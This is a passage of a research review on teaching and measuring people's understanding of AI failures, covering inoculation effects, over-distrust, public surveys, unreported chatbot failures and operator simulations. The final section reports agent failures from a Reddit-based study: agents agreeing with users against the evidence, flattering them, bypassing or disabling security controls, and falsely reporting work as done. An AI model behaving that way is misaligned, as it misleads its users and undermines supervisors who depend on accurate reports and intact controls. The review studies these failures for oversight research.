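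Research on misinformation suggests that the delay between teaching and testing matters. Inoculation teaches people to resist misleading messages by showing them weakened examples in advance. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which proposes using AI's failures in the same way, reports that inoculation's effects on misinformation weaken after about 13 days without a reminder. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* tested people at several points and compared reminders. One video explained again how to spot emotional manipulation, while another only repeated that misinformation was a threat. A law firm could similarly compare a short refresher on how to check a citation with an email warning that chatbots make mistakes.

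#### Near and far transfer

Transfer means applying a lesson to situations or systems it didn't cover. In near transfer, the new situation closely resembles the one taught. For example, staff who learned about the invented airline cases might look for invented cases in a brief on employment law. Far transfer involves a situation that differs more, such as suspecting that a chatbot's summary of a real medical article is wrong. People can pass a test of near transfer by following a rule like "look up every case", but that rule won't help them with the summary.

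A lesson may help people recognise only the failures it covers. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, participants learned to look for signs that AI had generated an image, such as incoherent text or a blurry background. Half of the AI-generated images in the test had at least one of the features in the tips, and the paper warns that the tips may not help people recognise images without them. Researchers could test this by scoring the two kinds of image separately.

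Students can also apply a lesson too broadly. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026), 162 first-year computing students in Finland trained a tiny language model in a web browser. They chose the text it learned from and watched its output change from random letters into increasingly coherent sentences. Before and after this homework, they explained why language models sometimes produce incorrect or strange text.

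The number of students who blamed the training data rose from 20 to 62. Misconceptions, such as the idea that a language model searches the web badly, fell from 37 to 10. The study had no control group, and homework about training data was bound to make students think of it. But the students had to explain the failures in their own words, which is better evidence of understanding than a higher self-rating.

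Many students wrote that the training data was too small or the training too short. That is a good explanation for the failures of a tiny model trained for a few minutes, but a poor one for ChatGPT's invented court cases, since ChatGPT learned from an enormous amount of text. Pope and Tedre asked about language models in general, so we can't tell from the answers whether students would have applied the explanation to systems it doesn't fit. A question about a particular failure of a commercial chatbot would have tested this.

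#### When the system changes

Transfer to an updated model differs from most other kinds of transfer because the update can make the lesson false. For example, people who learned to spot AI-generated images by their garbled writing now have a misleading rule, because some image generators can produce coherent text. Clean lettering may even convince them that a fake image is real.

Researchers can measure this by testing both groups on the old and new versions. For example, the law firm's staff could judge whether a chatbot's answers are right.

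| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Taught | 80% correct | 55% correct |
| Untaught | 60% correct | 65% correct |

The taught group remembers the lesson well but now does worse than people who were never taught. A retention test that used only the old version's answers would make the lesson look successful. Researchers would also need to test the untaught group on both versions' answers to check whether the new ones are harder to judge in general. Teaching people how to verify an answer should help them more after an update than teaching them a list of the chatbot's current weaknesses.

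### Better judgement or general distrust?

Teaching people about AI's failures may make them distrust everything it produces. Some loss of trust can be good. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) cites a study in which AI literacy reduced trust in medical AI, a result the researchers interpreted as "informed skepticism". Lower trust becomes a problem when people reject good answers as readily as bad ones.

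These outcomes look the same on a test that contains only failures. Suppose staff judge 20 chatbot answers, ten right and ten wrong, before and after taking one of two courses.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either course | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| After course A | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| After course B | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 16 of 20 |

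Course A only made people more cautious. They accepted four fewer wrong answers and four fewer correct ones, and d', which measures how well people separate errors from correct answers, stayed at about 0.6. Course B raised d' to about 1.7. The courses would have looked equally good if the test had used only the ten wrong answers.

In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (2023), Guay, Berinsky and colleagues make the same argument about teaching people to spot false news. They recommend subtracting people's average belief in false items from their average belief in true ones, then checking each average separately to see which changed. They also point out that true news is much more common than false news, so a lesson that reduces belief in both can do more harm than good.

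#### Two experiments with good and bad suggestions

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, while the other gave only a general introduction. Immediately afterwards, the students attempted eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them.

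*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, all the pupils did six science exercises with a chatbot, and each exercise came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed to give a good answer.

| | Good suggestions accepted | Bad suggestions accepted | Difference |
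|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, full text | 63% | 49% | 14 points |
| Estonia, introduction only | 81% | 56% | 25 points |
| France, workshop | 74% | 52% | 23 points |
| France, no workshop | 79% | 67% | 12 points |

In Estonia, the full text seems to have produced general distrust. Students who read it rejected correct advice almost twice as often as the others (37% compared with 19%, p = .025). They also accepted wrong advice slightly less often, but that difference was not significant. Yet they rated themselves as better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. The study was small, and the researchers excluded five students for reading the full text in under 30 seconds, which may have left a more diligent group to compare with everyone who read the introduction.

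Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau got a similar result when they gave people AI advice on classifying geometric shapes and made the advice worse as the experiment went on. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*.

The French results are more encouraging. The workshop group was less willing to accept bad prompts and about as willing to accept good ones. But the evidence that the group became better at telling the two apart is weak, because its average d' of 0.53 was not significantly higher than the others' 0.28 (p = .15).

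The pupils' behaviour after accepting a bad prompt is stronger evidence. Those who had attended the workshop asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and scored slightly higher on the exercises (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3). In the workshop they had practised predicting whether a prompt would work, checking the answer and revising the prompt, whereas the Estonian students had only read a text for about four minutes.

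The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the exercises. The two-day delay is better than none, but much shorter than the 13 days after which inoculation effects seem to weaken.

#### Trusting less without using less

*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested for selective caution in 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. One group watched an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw images with the same messages, and a third saw neither. Participants then rated how likely they would be to use ChatGPT in seven situations, including lower-risk ones such as learning about a health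 condition and higher-risk ones such as interpreting a blood test.

| | Animation | Images | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ChatGPT, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Trust in ChatGPT, out of 5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Intention to use it for higher-risk questions, out of 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Intention to use it for lower-risk questions, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Trust fell, but people were just as willing to use ChatGPT for lower-risk questions. A researcher who measured only trust might have concluded that the lessons had made people less willing to use ChatGPT for any question. But the lessons had explained which kinds of question were riskier, so the willingness ratings may partly show that people remembered what they had just heard. These ratings also measure intentions, and Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always do what they intend. The lessons were based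 on ChatGPT as it was in early 2024, before it could draw on real sources in its answers, so which questions are risky may have changed since.

#### Resisting persuasion

Selective caution about persuasion is harder to measure, because being persuaded isn't always a mistake. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some read a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. Everyone then discussed a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their view.

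The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Their general trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that the warning didn't make people distrust AI in general, but a trust rating doesn't measure how they would have treated good information. The experiments didn't test this either, because every chatbot in them was trying to persuade. Adding a chatbot that gave balanced information would show whether people also learned less from it after reading the warning.

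Fan and colleagues did include legitimate persuasion, and their tutorial made the charity appeal and the hotel recommendation less successful, as well as the unexplained request for money. They accept that it may have made people more resistant to persuasion in general. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the unexplained request. That could be a sign of better judgement, but the comparison leaves out everyone who refused, and the tutorial may have changed who refused.

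#### The price of caution

Even when people haven't had a lesson, those who reject more of an AI system's wrong advice can also reject more of its correct advice. In an art task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), people who did better when an AI system misled them tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −.42). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared ways of displaying an AI system's advice. With one display, people overrode 44% of the wrong advice and followed 68% of the correct advice. With another, they overrode 35% and followed 77%. The displays changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they could tell when it was wrong.

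More caution can still be worthwhile, depending on what people do when they are suspicious. Suppose the law firm's chatbot gives 90 right answers and ten wrong ones. After course A, staff would accept four fewer wrong answers but reject 36 more right ones. If rejecting an answer means spending two minutes looking up a case, the extra checks on right answers take only a little over an hour. If it means redoing the research from scratch each time, the firm might be better off without the chatbot.

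## What the public knows about AI failures

Most people learn about AI's failures from the news or from using a chatbot rather than from a course, and researchers find out what they know mainly through surveys. But a survey question about AI's risks can measure concern (how much a failure worries people), awareness (whether they know it can happen) or understanding (whether they know what causes it).

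| What the question measures | Example |
|---|---|
| Concern | How worried are you about chatbots inventing court cases? |
| Awareness | Can a chatbot cite a court case that doesn't exist? |
| Grasp | Why might a chatbot cite a court case that doesn't exist? |

Worry about AI, knowledge of its failures, and the ability to explain them don't always occur together. A retired teacher may worry a great deal about AI without knowing that chatbots invent sources. An engineer who can explain why they do it may not be worried, because she looks up every source.

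### Worry and awareness in opinion polls

In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. People can answer this question without knowing anything about how AI systems fail. Strong concern may come from following the news about the Hugging Face break-in or from watching *The Terminator*. People who aren't concerned may have studied the dangers and decided that developers can manage them, or may never have thought about the subject.

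Roser compared five polls of general attitudes to AI and found more negative views than positive ones in all of them. In one, by Pew Research Center, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer, which not every poll offers. In 2021 the concerned outnumbered the excited by only about two to one. Worry has grown, but the polls don't show whether people have also learned more about AI's failures. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in a Gallup survey of several countries, wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Frequent use may have taught people about AI's failures, but the survey's results on fear don't show whether it did.

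Pollsters also use "awareness" to mean having heard of AI at all. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 96% of US adults had heard at least a little about AI. The share who had heard a lot rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. Only 18% were very or extremely confident in their ability to use chatbots, although about half of adults didn't use them. These figures are all self-reported, and none of them is about AI failures.

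Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) asked 1,503 US adults directly about failures in a May 2025 survey, reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Most also said it at least sometimes gets facts wrong, makes up things that don't exist and fails to follow instructions.

Concern about AI may also affect these answers. Kelley and colleagues found that people who were very or extremely concerned about generative AI had about 4.6 times the odds of saying it often makes mistakes as people who weren't concerned. This estimate adjusts for how familiar people were with generative AI and how they used it. Learning about mistakes may have made people worry, but worried people may also be more willing to agree with any criticism of AI.

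### A survey based on real incidents

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more detailed way to measure awareness. They wrote 24 short scenarios based on real incidents, many from public databases of AI incidents and others from stories people had told them. Nearly all involved a fictional chatbot called Waso, so that people's opinions of a real product wouldn't influence their answers.

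The scenarios covered 12 failure modes, with two scenarios for each. Li and colleagues use "failure mode" broadly, to include decisions by developers and misuse by users as well as bad outputs, so some of their failure modes are closer to causes than to kinds of failure. The 12 modes fall roughly into three groups.

| Group | Failure modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | Hallucination, poor commonsense reasoning, faulty safety features, failure to meet the user's expectations | Waso cites a local law that doesn't exist |
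| Developers' decisions | Problematic data collection, poor-quality data, lack of transparency about what the system can do | Waso gives out a real person's phone number |
| How people use AI | Malicious, improper, undisclosed, unanticipated or disputed use | Students have Waso write their essays |

In August 2025 the researchers recruited 960 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person saw one scenario in one of two formats. About half read only the setting, such as asking Waso for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy, then described something that could go wrong and rated how likely it was. The others also read what went wrong, such as Waso suggesting a recipe containing nuts without a warning, and rated how likely something similar was in the real world. Everyone then described a possible consequence and said who should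 deal with the harms of generative AI. The most common answers were governments and regulators (48.9%) and AI companies (46.7%), while 11.6% named users.

To catch people who used a chatbot to write their answers, the researchers added an instruction to mention a particular word, in small white text, after each open question. Participants couldn't see the instruction, but anyone who copied the question into a chatbot would copy it too.

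#### How experts checked the scenarios

Eight people with training in responsible AI, seven of them students, checked whether the scenarios illustrated the intended failure modes. Each expert reviewed 12 scenarios, with four experts reviewing each one. They first chose the failure modes they thought could explain what had happened, then read the researchers' reason for the intended failure mode and said whether they agreed that it was a plausible explanation.

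At least three of the four experts agreed on 21 of the 24 scenarios. The researchers discussed the other three and reclassified two under a failure mode the experts had chosen. In one of these, Waso kept describing a female doctor although the user had asked for a male one. The researchers had written it as an example of a faulty safety feature, but the experts classified it as a failure to meet the user's expectations.

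The experts' agreement on 21 scenarios is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they had already read an argument for the intended answer and only had to find it plausible. In four of the 21, at least three experts had initially picked another failure mode. In one of these four, Waso, marketed as a "robot lawyer", cited court cases that didn't exist. The researchers meant the scenario to show a lack of transparency about what Waso could do, but most of the experts had initially identified hallucination. Both answers seem right, which makes it hard to choose between them, and anyone writing an answer key for a diagnosis test would face the same difficulty.

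The experts also checked only the scenarios. They can confirm that a scenario about a nonexistent law is a good example of hallucination, but not that people who don't mention hallucination are unaware of it.

#### What participants said

When participants saw only the setting, they named hallucination in 26.7% of their answers about what could go wrong, and poor output, such as text that was too long or sounded robotic, in 27.8%. The 95% interval for hallucination, based on about 480 answers, is roughly 23% to 31%. Few people mentioned problematic data collection, a lack of transparency about what a system can do, or malicious use. Li and colleagues conclude that people are widely aware of failures they can see in a system's output but often unaware of those that begin with developers' decisions.

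The sample may have affected this result, because 93% of participants already used generative AI and 85% had used ChatGPT. A Pew survey that Li and colleagues cite put ChatGPT use at 34% of US adults. People who didn't use generative AI mentioned data collection more often, and one described the technology as "built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism." A sample with more non-users might have mentioned developers' decisions more often and bad outputs less often.

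The consequences participants described depended more on the setting than on the failure mode. Two scenarios illustrated poor commonsense reasoning. In one, Waso told someone writing a trivia quiz that no African country's name starts with K, and participants mostly expected people to form false beliefs or lose trust in Waso. In the other, Waso suggested the recipe with nuts, and participants expected an injury. Within a setting, participants often named similar consequences whether or not they had read what went wrong.

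Part of this pattern follows from the question, because the consequences of any mistake depend on where it happens. Participants needed to know about nut allergies, but nothing about AI, to predict the injury. The answers are more useful for deciding which warnings people need. Someone who would never connect "AI can make mistakes" with a dinner party might still take notice of a warning about recipes and allergies.

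### Does failing to mention a failure mean not knowing about it?

An open question, which people answer in their own words, measures what comes to mind at that moment. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans for the first type of AI they thought of, 29% named chatbots. But 87% said in the same survey that they had heard at least a little about chatbots (Gottfried et al.), so most of the people who didn't name chatbots had evidently heard of them.

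The Carnegie Mellon results show the same problem. When participants explained their opinion of generative AI's capabilities, 15.3% of their answers mentioned hallucination. Later in the survey, when they considered a particular setting, the share was 26.7%, although nobody had taught them anything in between. The setting probably reminded some of them of a failure they already knew about.

A setting can also steer people away from the failure the researchers have in mind. In one scenario, a bored user asks Waso for the addresses of fun places nearby. The intended failure was that Waso would reveal a real person's name, email address and phone number. Predicting a wrong address would have been a sensible answer, but it wouldn't have counted as awareness of problematic data collection. Participants had to describe only one thing that could go wrong, so someone who gave that answer might also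 have thought of the intended failure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that most scenarios cast participants as Waso's user, which may have made them less likely to think of malicious use.

People who read about a failure often found it believable, even if few others had thought of it. They generally rated failures caused by how people use AI as the most likely. Everyone who read about students having Waso write their essays thought it very likely, but only one person who read about Waso producing gibberish instead of a summary thought the same of that failure. These ratings are another reason not to assume that everyone who left out a failure was unaware of it. They don't prove that people knew about the failures beforehand, though, because the people rating them had just read a description.

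Four questions asked of US adults between May and August 2025 show how much the format matters. Kelley and colleagues cite the first, from a Pew survey.

| What people answered | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why they rated AI's risks to society as high | Open | 3% named mistakes, including hallucinations |
| Why they held their opinion of generative AI's capabilities | Open | 15% named hallucination |
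| What could go wrong in a particular setting | Open | 27% named hallucination |
| How often generative AI makes up things that don't exist | Choice of answers | More than half said at least sometimes |

The questions and samples differ, so the figures don't measure the effect of format precisely. Someone who knows about hallucinations may still think job losses are a better reason to rate AI's risks as high. But a researcher with only the first figure could report that hardly anyone knows about AI's mistakes, while one with only the last could report that most people do.

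#### The problem with recognition questions

In a recognition question, people choose from a list or say whether a statement is true. This gives them credit for things they know but didn't recall unprompted, but it also lets them guess. Someone who has never thought about whether AI makes things up can safely answer "sometimes", because most things occasionally go wrong.

Researchers could detect this by also asking about failures that don't happen, such as a chatbot that can answer only one question a day about each country. If 70% of people say they have heard of a real failure and 40% say they have heard of the invented one, 70% is too high an estimate of awareness. To check whether participants were paying attention, Li and colleagues similarly included a nonexistent AI tool in a list of tools participants might have used.

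Researchers can also ask the open question first, so that the recognition question's list of failures doesn't give people ideas. The open question shows which failures people think of without help, and the recognition question shows which others they may know about. The failures people think of without help may be more relevant to everyday use, since chatbots rarely list possible failures before answering.

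### Does the public understand the causes?

Neither format of the Carnegie Mellon survey asks people why a failure happens. A person who writes "it could make up a law" is aware of hallucination but may believe that Waso found the law in a faulty database. Even someone who names data collection may object to it only on ethical grounds, without connecting it to any particular output.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) asked some participants how large language models generate text. The four options were predicting the next most likely word, copying text, using search engines and following strict rules. Guessing can greatly inflate the share of correct answers to such a question. If 40% of the public chose the right answer, for example, the usual correction for guessing would put the share who knew it at only 20%.

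The answer key is also open to dispute. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists "next-token prediction" as a misconception, although many quizzes mark a similar answer as correct.

The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, asked Americans a similar question about how a tool like ChatGPT answers a question. 45% thought it looked up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses. At most about a third chose a better answer, and some of them may have guessed or been unsure. People who think ChatGPT uses a database could trust an invented source, as Schwartz did when he thought it was a search engine. But many chatbots can now search the web, so some people who chose the database answer may have been thinking of that feature.

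A question about terminology is less informative, for the same reason that vocabulary questions in AI literacy tests are. YouGov found in April 2026 that 34% of Americans knew what "LLM" stands for. The figure was 41% among daily AI users, 60% among Generation Z and 18% among baby boomers.

The most trustworthy estimates for a whole country come from probability samples, in which researchers select people at random from the population. Online panels that anyone can join may attract unusual people or careless answers. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

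By late 2026, nobody appeared to have given a quiz about AI failures to probability samples in more than one country. Existing AI literacy tests would not solve this, because few of their questions are about failures. Researchers can therefore use international polls to compare how worried people are about AI, but not how well they understand its failures.

A short set of questions could reveal more about what the public knows. It could include, for example, a two-tier question about which request is most likely to make an AI system invent a source. Translators would need to check that the question was equally difficult in each language. Pollsters would also need local examples, because in Brazil or Japan a question about US court cases might test knowledge of American law rather than of AI failures.

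### Failures that users don't report

Records of conversations show how people respond to failures when no researcher is prompting them. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. The users received free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details.

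AI models first labelled the conversations for signs such as a user's frustration or a correction by ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.6 then used those signs to identify failures in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, which Potts and Sudhof call an invisible failure. The failure was visible in another 12% and mixed in 9%.

When GPT-5.4 labelled a sample of 10,000 conversations using the same method, it agreed with Claude in 94% of cases. This suggests that the labels are fairly reliable, but two AI models can make the same mistake about what a user wanted. For example, both might assume that a dull poem disappointed a user when the user liked it.

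#### Reasons for silence

The 79% figure includes failures that users may have noticed. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the record ends before they could have reacted to the answer. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. This lower figure is probably a better guide to how often people who continue a conversation say nothing about a failure, although it leaves out everyone who gave up after one answer.

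Some users don't notice when an AI system fails. Potts and Sudhof call it "the confidence trap" when ChatGPT gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen even when people are looking for errors. Participants evaluated answers from several language models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features such as fluent writing, and accepted wrong answers that were well written.

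Other users notice a problem but tolerate it. Someone who wants ideas for a birthday party may ignore two bad suggestions out of ten. Reeves (2026) argues in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* that many people accept plausible answers because they are convenient. His evidence includes a nationally representative British study by Ipsos, in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links. The study was part of a project on how AI affects publishers, who have an interest in this interpretation because they lose readers when people don't follow links. Users who didn't click could also have checked the answer in some other way or had no reason to doubt it.

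Users may also abandon the conversation abruptly, without explanation. This pattern, called "the walkaway", was the most common in the data. A user who left might have been annoyed by a useless answer, or might have believed a false one and gone off to use it. They might even have handled the failure well. Someone who asks for three court cases, looks them up, finds that one is fake and closes the chatbot has responded sensibly, but the record shows only that the conversation ended.

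It isn't clear how common such silent checking is. About 75% of the people Kelley and colleagues asked said they checked generative AI's output at least some of the time. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 34% of daily users said they always verified answers, and 9% of people overall said they never did. People may exaggerate how often they check.

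Visible failures were especially common in conversations about software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers are better at spotting mistakes and more inclined to object to them. Failures are also obvious when code doesn't run, whereas a false statement about history looks much like a true one. A low rate of complaints may therefore mean that failures are hard to see rather than rare.

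Potts and Sudhof also tested whether their results still applied to newer models. They had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the user messages from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is good evidence that the models had improved. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but we can learn almost nothing about users from this because none of them saw the new answers.

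To learn why users stay silent, researchers could ask a random sample of them, soon after a conversation, whether the answer was good enough and what they did with it. Experts could check the same answers separately. A user who was satisfied with a false answer probably missed the failure, while one who described the error and explained why it didn't matter had tolerated it. The researchers would also need to ask about conversations without failures, so that being asked didn't suggest something had gone wrong.

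## Testing the people who operate or supervise AI systems

An operator may have only minutes to correct an AI system's mistake, while someone who misses a chatbot's mistake can often correct it later. A mistake by the operator's system may also affect people who never see the system. Operators therefore have to notice a failure while busy with other work, then take over without making things worse. Researchers can test whether operators can do this by simulating a failure.

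### Simulating a failure

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to approve or reject loan applications. An operator watches its decisions on a dashboard and can pause it. After a software change, the system starts reading monthly incomes as annual ones, so it rejects people who could easily afford a loan. Researchers could test the operator in four steps:

1. The operator supervises normal decisions for a while, with ordinary interruptions such as emails.
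2. The researchers introduce the fault without warning.
3. They pause the simulation, hide the screen, and ask what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.
4. They restart the simulation and record whether, when and how the operator takes over.

The practice of pausing a task to question the operator comes from aviation research. In the 1980s Mica Endsley developed a method of freezing a flight simulation and asking pilots what they had perceived, what it meant and what would happen next. The screen is hidden during the questions so that pilots can't look up the answers.

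| Ability | A good response |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Spots the jump in rejections within a few minutes |
| Explaining | Says that the recorded incomes are far too low |
| Predicting | Expects the system to go on rejecting people with good incomes |
| Responding | Pauses the system, handles urgent applications by hand, and has the earlier rejections reviewed |

An operator who pauses the system but leaves the earlier rejections in place has stopped the failure without repairing the damage. A test that ended when the operator paused the system would miss this.

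As in other tests, some sessions should contain no fault, to reveal operators who stop the system after every odd decision. Researchers should pause those sessions too, so that operators don't take a pause as a sign of a fault. They should also report how many operators took over in time, because an average response time leaves out those who never responded.

People who know they are taking a test expect something to go wrong. At work, they may go months without seeing a failure and stop looking closely. Operators may therefore catch failures in a simulation that they would miss at work. Airports reduce this problem with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A bank could similarly slip fictional applications into an operator's normal work, as long as these couldn't affect real customers.

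### Pilots, drivers and clinicians

In a 1994 experiment, Nadine Sarter and David Woods used a simulated flight to test how well 20 airline pilots understood the flight management system, a cockpit computer that can guide an aircraft along a planned route. They had already collected reports of situations in which the automation surprised pilots, and they built the flight around such situations. Events during the flight tested whether the pilots knew how the system worked, could apply that knowledge at the right moment, and kept track of what the system was doing.

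The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but the experiment revealed gaps in their understanding that could affect their performance in unusual situations when time was short. Years of smooth flights would not necessarily have exposed those gaps. Sarter and Woods could write an answer key more easily than researchers studying AI often can, because engineers had specified how the flight management system should behave in each of its modes.

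Drivers receive much less training than pilots. For *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked roughly 2,000 US drivers what people could safely do while using five different driver-assistance systems. For Tesla's Autopilot, 48% thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel, although Tesla told drivers to keep them on. At most 33% thought so for any other system. The survey gave participants only the systems' names, so it mainly measured what those names suggested, not what owners knew about their cars.

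Correcting such beliefs may not be enough to change how people drive. *Should I Take Over?* (2019), a simulator experiment by Anika Boelhouwer and colleagues, gave some drivers extra information about what a partly automated car could and couldn't do. The information alone didn't help them decide correctly when to take over. But in a 2021 simulator study by John Gaspar and colleagues, drivers who better understood adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, responded faster in situations the system couldn't handle. Accurate knowledge may therefore help, even if reading about a system's limits doesn't reliably produce it. Driver-assistance systems have changed considerably since these studies.

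In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would help clinicians detect a diagnostic system's error pattern. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge the causes of patients' breathing failure from case descriptions, some of which came with an AI system's predictions. The researchers had given some of the systems a consistent bias, such as rating pneumonia as likely in very old patients. As an explanation, some clinicians also saw which parts of a chest X-ray had supposedly influenced the prediction. If the system was biased, the highlighted parts could be irrelevant to the diagnosis, which was a clue that something was wrong.

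| What clinicians saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 73.0% |
| Normal system | 75.9% |
| Normal system with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased system | 61.7% |
| Biased system with explanations | 63.9% |

The explanations didn't significantly reduce the harm from the biased systems. Similarly, in the earlier trial, errors planted in ChatGPT's output misled doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Neither experiment fully tested an operator's job, because the clinicians judged written cases and never had to take over from a system acting on its own.

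### Supervising AI agents

An agent may work for hours on a task, choosing its own steps, and its supervisor may see little more than its final report. One problem that can result is *plan continuation error*, an aviation term for when a pilot, or in this case an agent, sticks to a plan that events have made unsuitable. *Babysitting AI Agents*, the October 2026 study whose participants described their own experiences of failures, lists this among 23 ways agents depart from what users expect. The researchers drew the list from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents.

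They then recruited 73 people who often delegated tasks to agents. Each participant read descriptions of five kinds of failure, each with a short scenario, and said whether they had experienced that kind. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how serious each failure was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate again.

| Kind of failure | People who had experienced it |
|---|---|
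| Agreeing with the user despite contrary evidence | 15 of 17 |
| Running on without making progress | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing or disabling a security control | 5 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 1 of 14 |

People can report only the failures they notice, so the figures for the last two may be low because these failures are rare or because they are hard to see. Participants tended to rate more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice (a correlation of −.61 across the 23 kinds). This is worrying for anyone supervising agents, although the ratings don't show how often people would catch the failures in practice.

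#### Experience is not comprehension

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who considered it plausible but hadn't experienced it. They were also more willing to delegate again. They may have learned to deal with the failure, but selection could also explain these differences. Anyone who reported experiencing a failure must have noticed it at least once, and people who had given up on agents after a bad experience were unlikely to be in a study of frequent users.

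None of these ratings has a right answer. Suppose an agent disables a security control, and two people say they are unlikely to delegate again. One realises that the agent had more access than it needed, while the other thinks it was trying to sabotage the company. They give the same rating, but the first person is much better prepared to prevent the next failure.

The participants' descriptions of how they would respond come closer to showing understanding. One had examined every change an agent made to some code, discarded them all and redone the fix by hand. That person now reviews the changes "rather than trusting the agent's summary". This is sensible, but the researchers sorted the responses by type and did not score how well they would work. The most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions, at 36%. That could help with an agent that misunderstood its task, but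 it is a weak safeguard against one that ignores instructions.

Asking operators what failures they have seen would also miss some. At the start of the study, 36 of the 73 participants described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Nobody mentioned an agent being too flattering or apologetic, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read about this said they had experienced it. A bank that interviewed its operators should therefore show them examples as well.

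#### The missing test

In a September 2026 review that compared self-ratings with test scores, Verí also looked for tests of the decisions that supervising an agent requires. None of the 24 publications at the centre of the review contained a validated test for individuals that covered all the decisions below. The situations show how a simulation could test each decision, and several follow Verí's suggestions.

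| Decision | Situation that could test it |
|---|---|
| Give the agent only the access it needs | The task is to read some files, but the agent asks for permission to change them |
| Recognise that a plan no longer works | New information contradicts the plan halfway through |
| Recover from an error | The agent has built on a wrong assumption, but a saved version from before the error exists |
| Keep the review independent | The agent that did the work offers to check it |
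| Keep parallel agents from interfering | Two agents are about to edit the same file |
| Check that the work was done | The agent reports that every test passed, but its log shows no tests |
| Report what remains unchecked | The deadline arrives with one check failed and another not run |

Checking that the work was done matters because agents can misreport it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, about 10% of the failures that Reddit users described involved an agent giving a false account of its actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. An operator who knows a lot about language models could still accept such a report.

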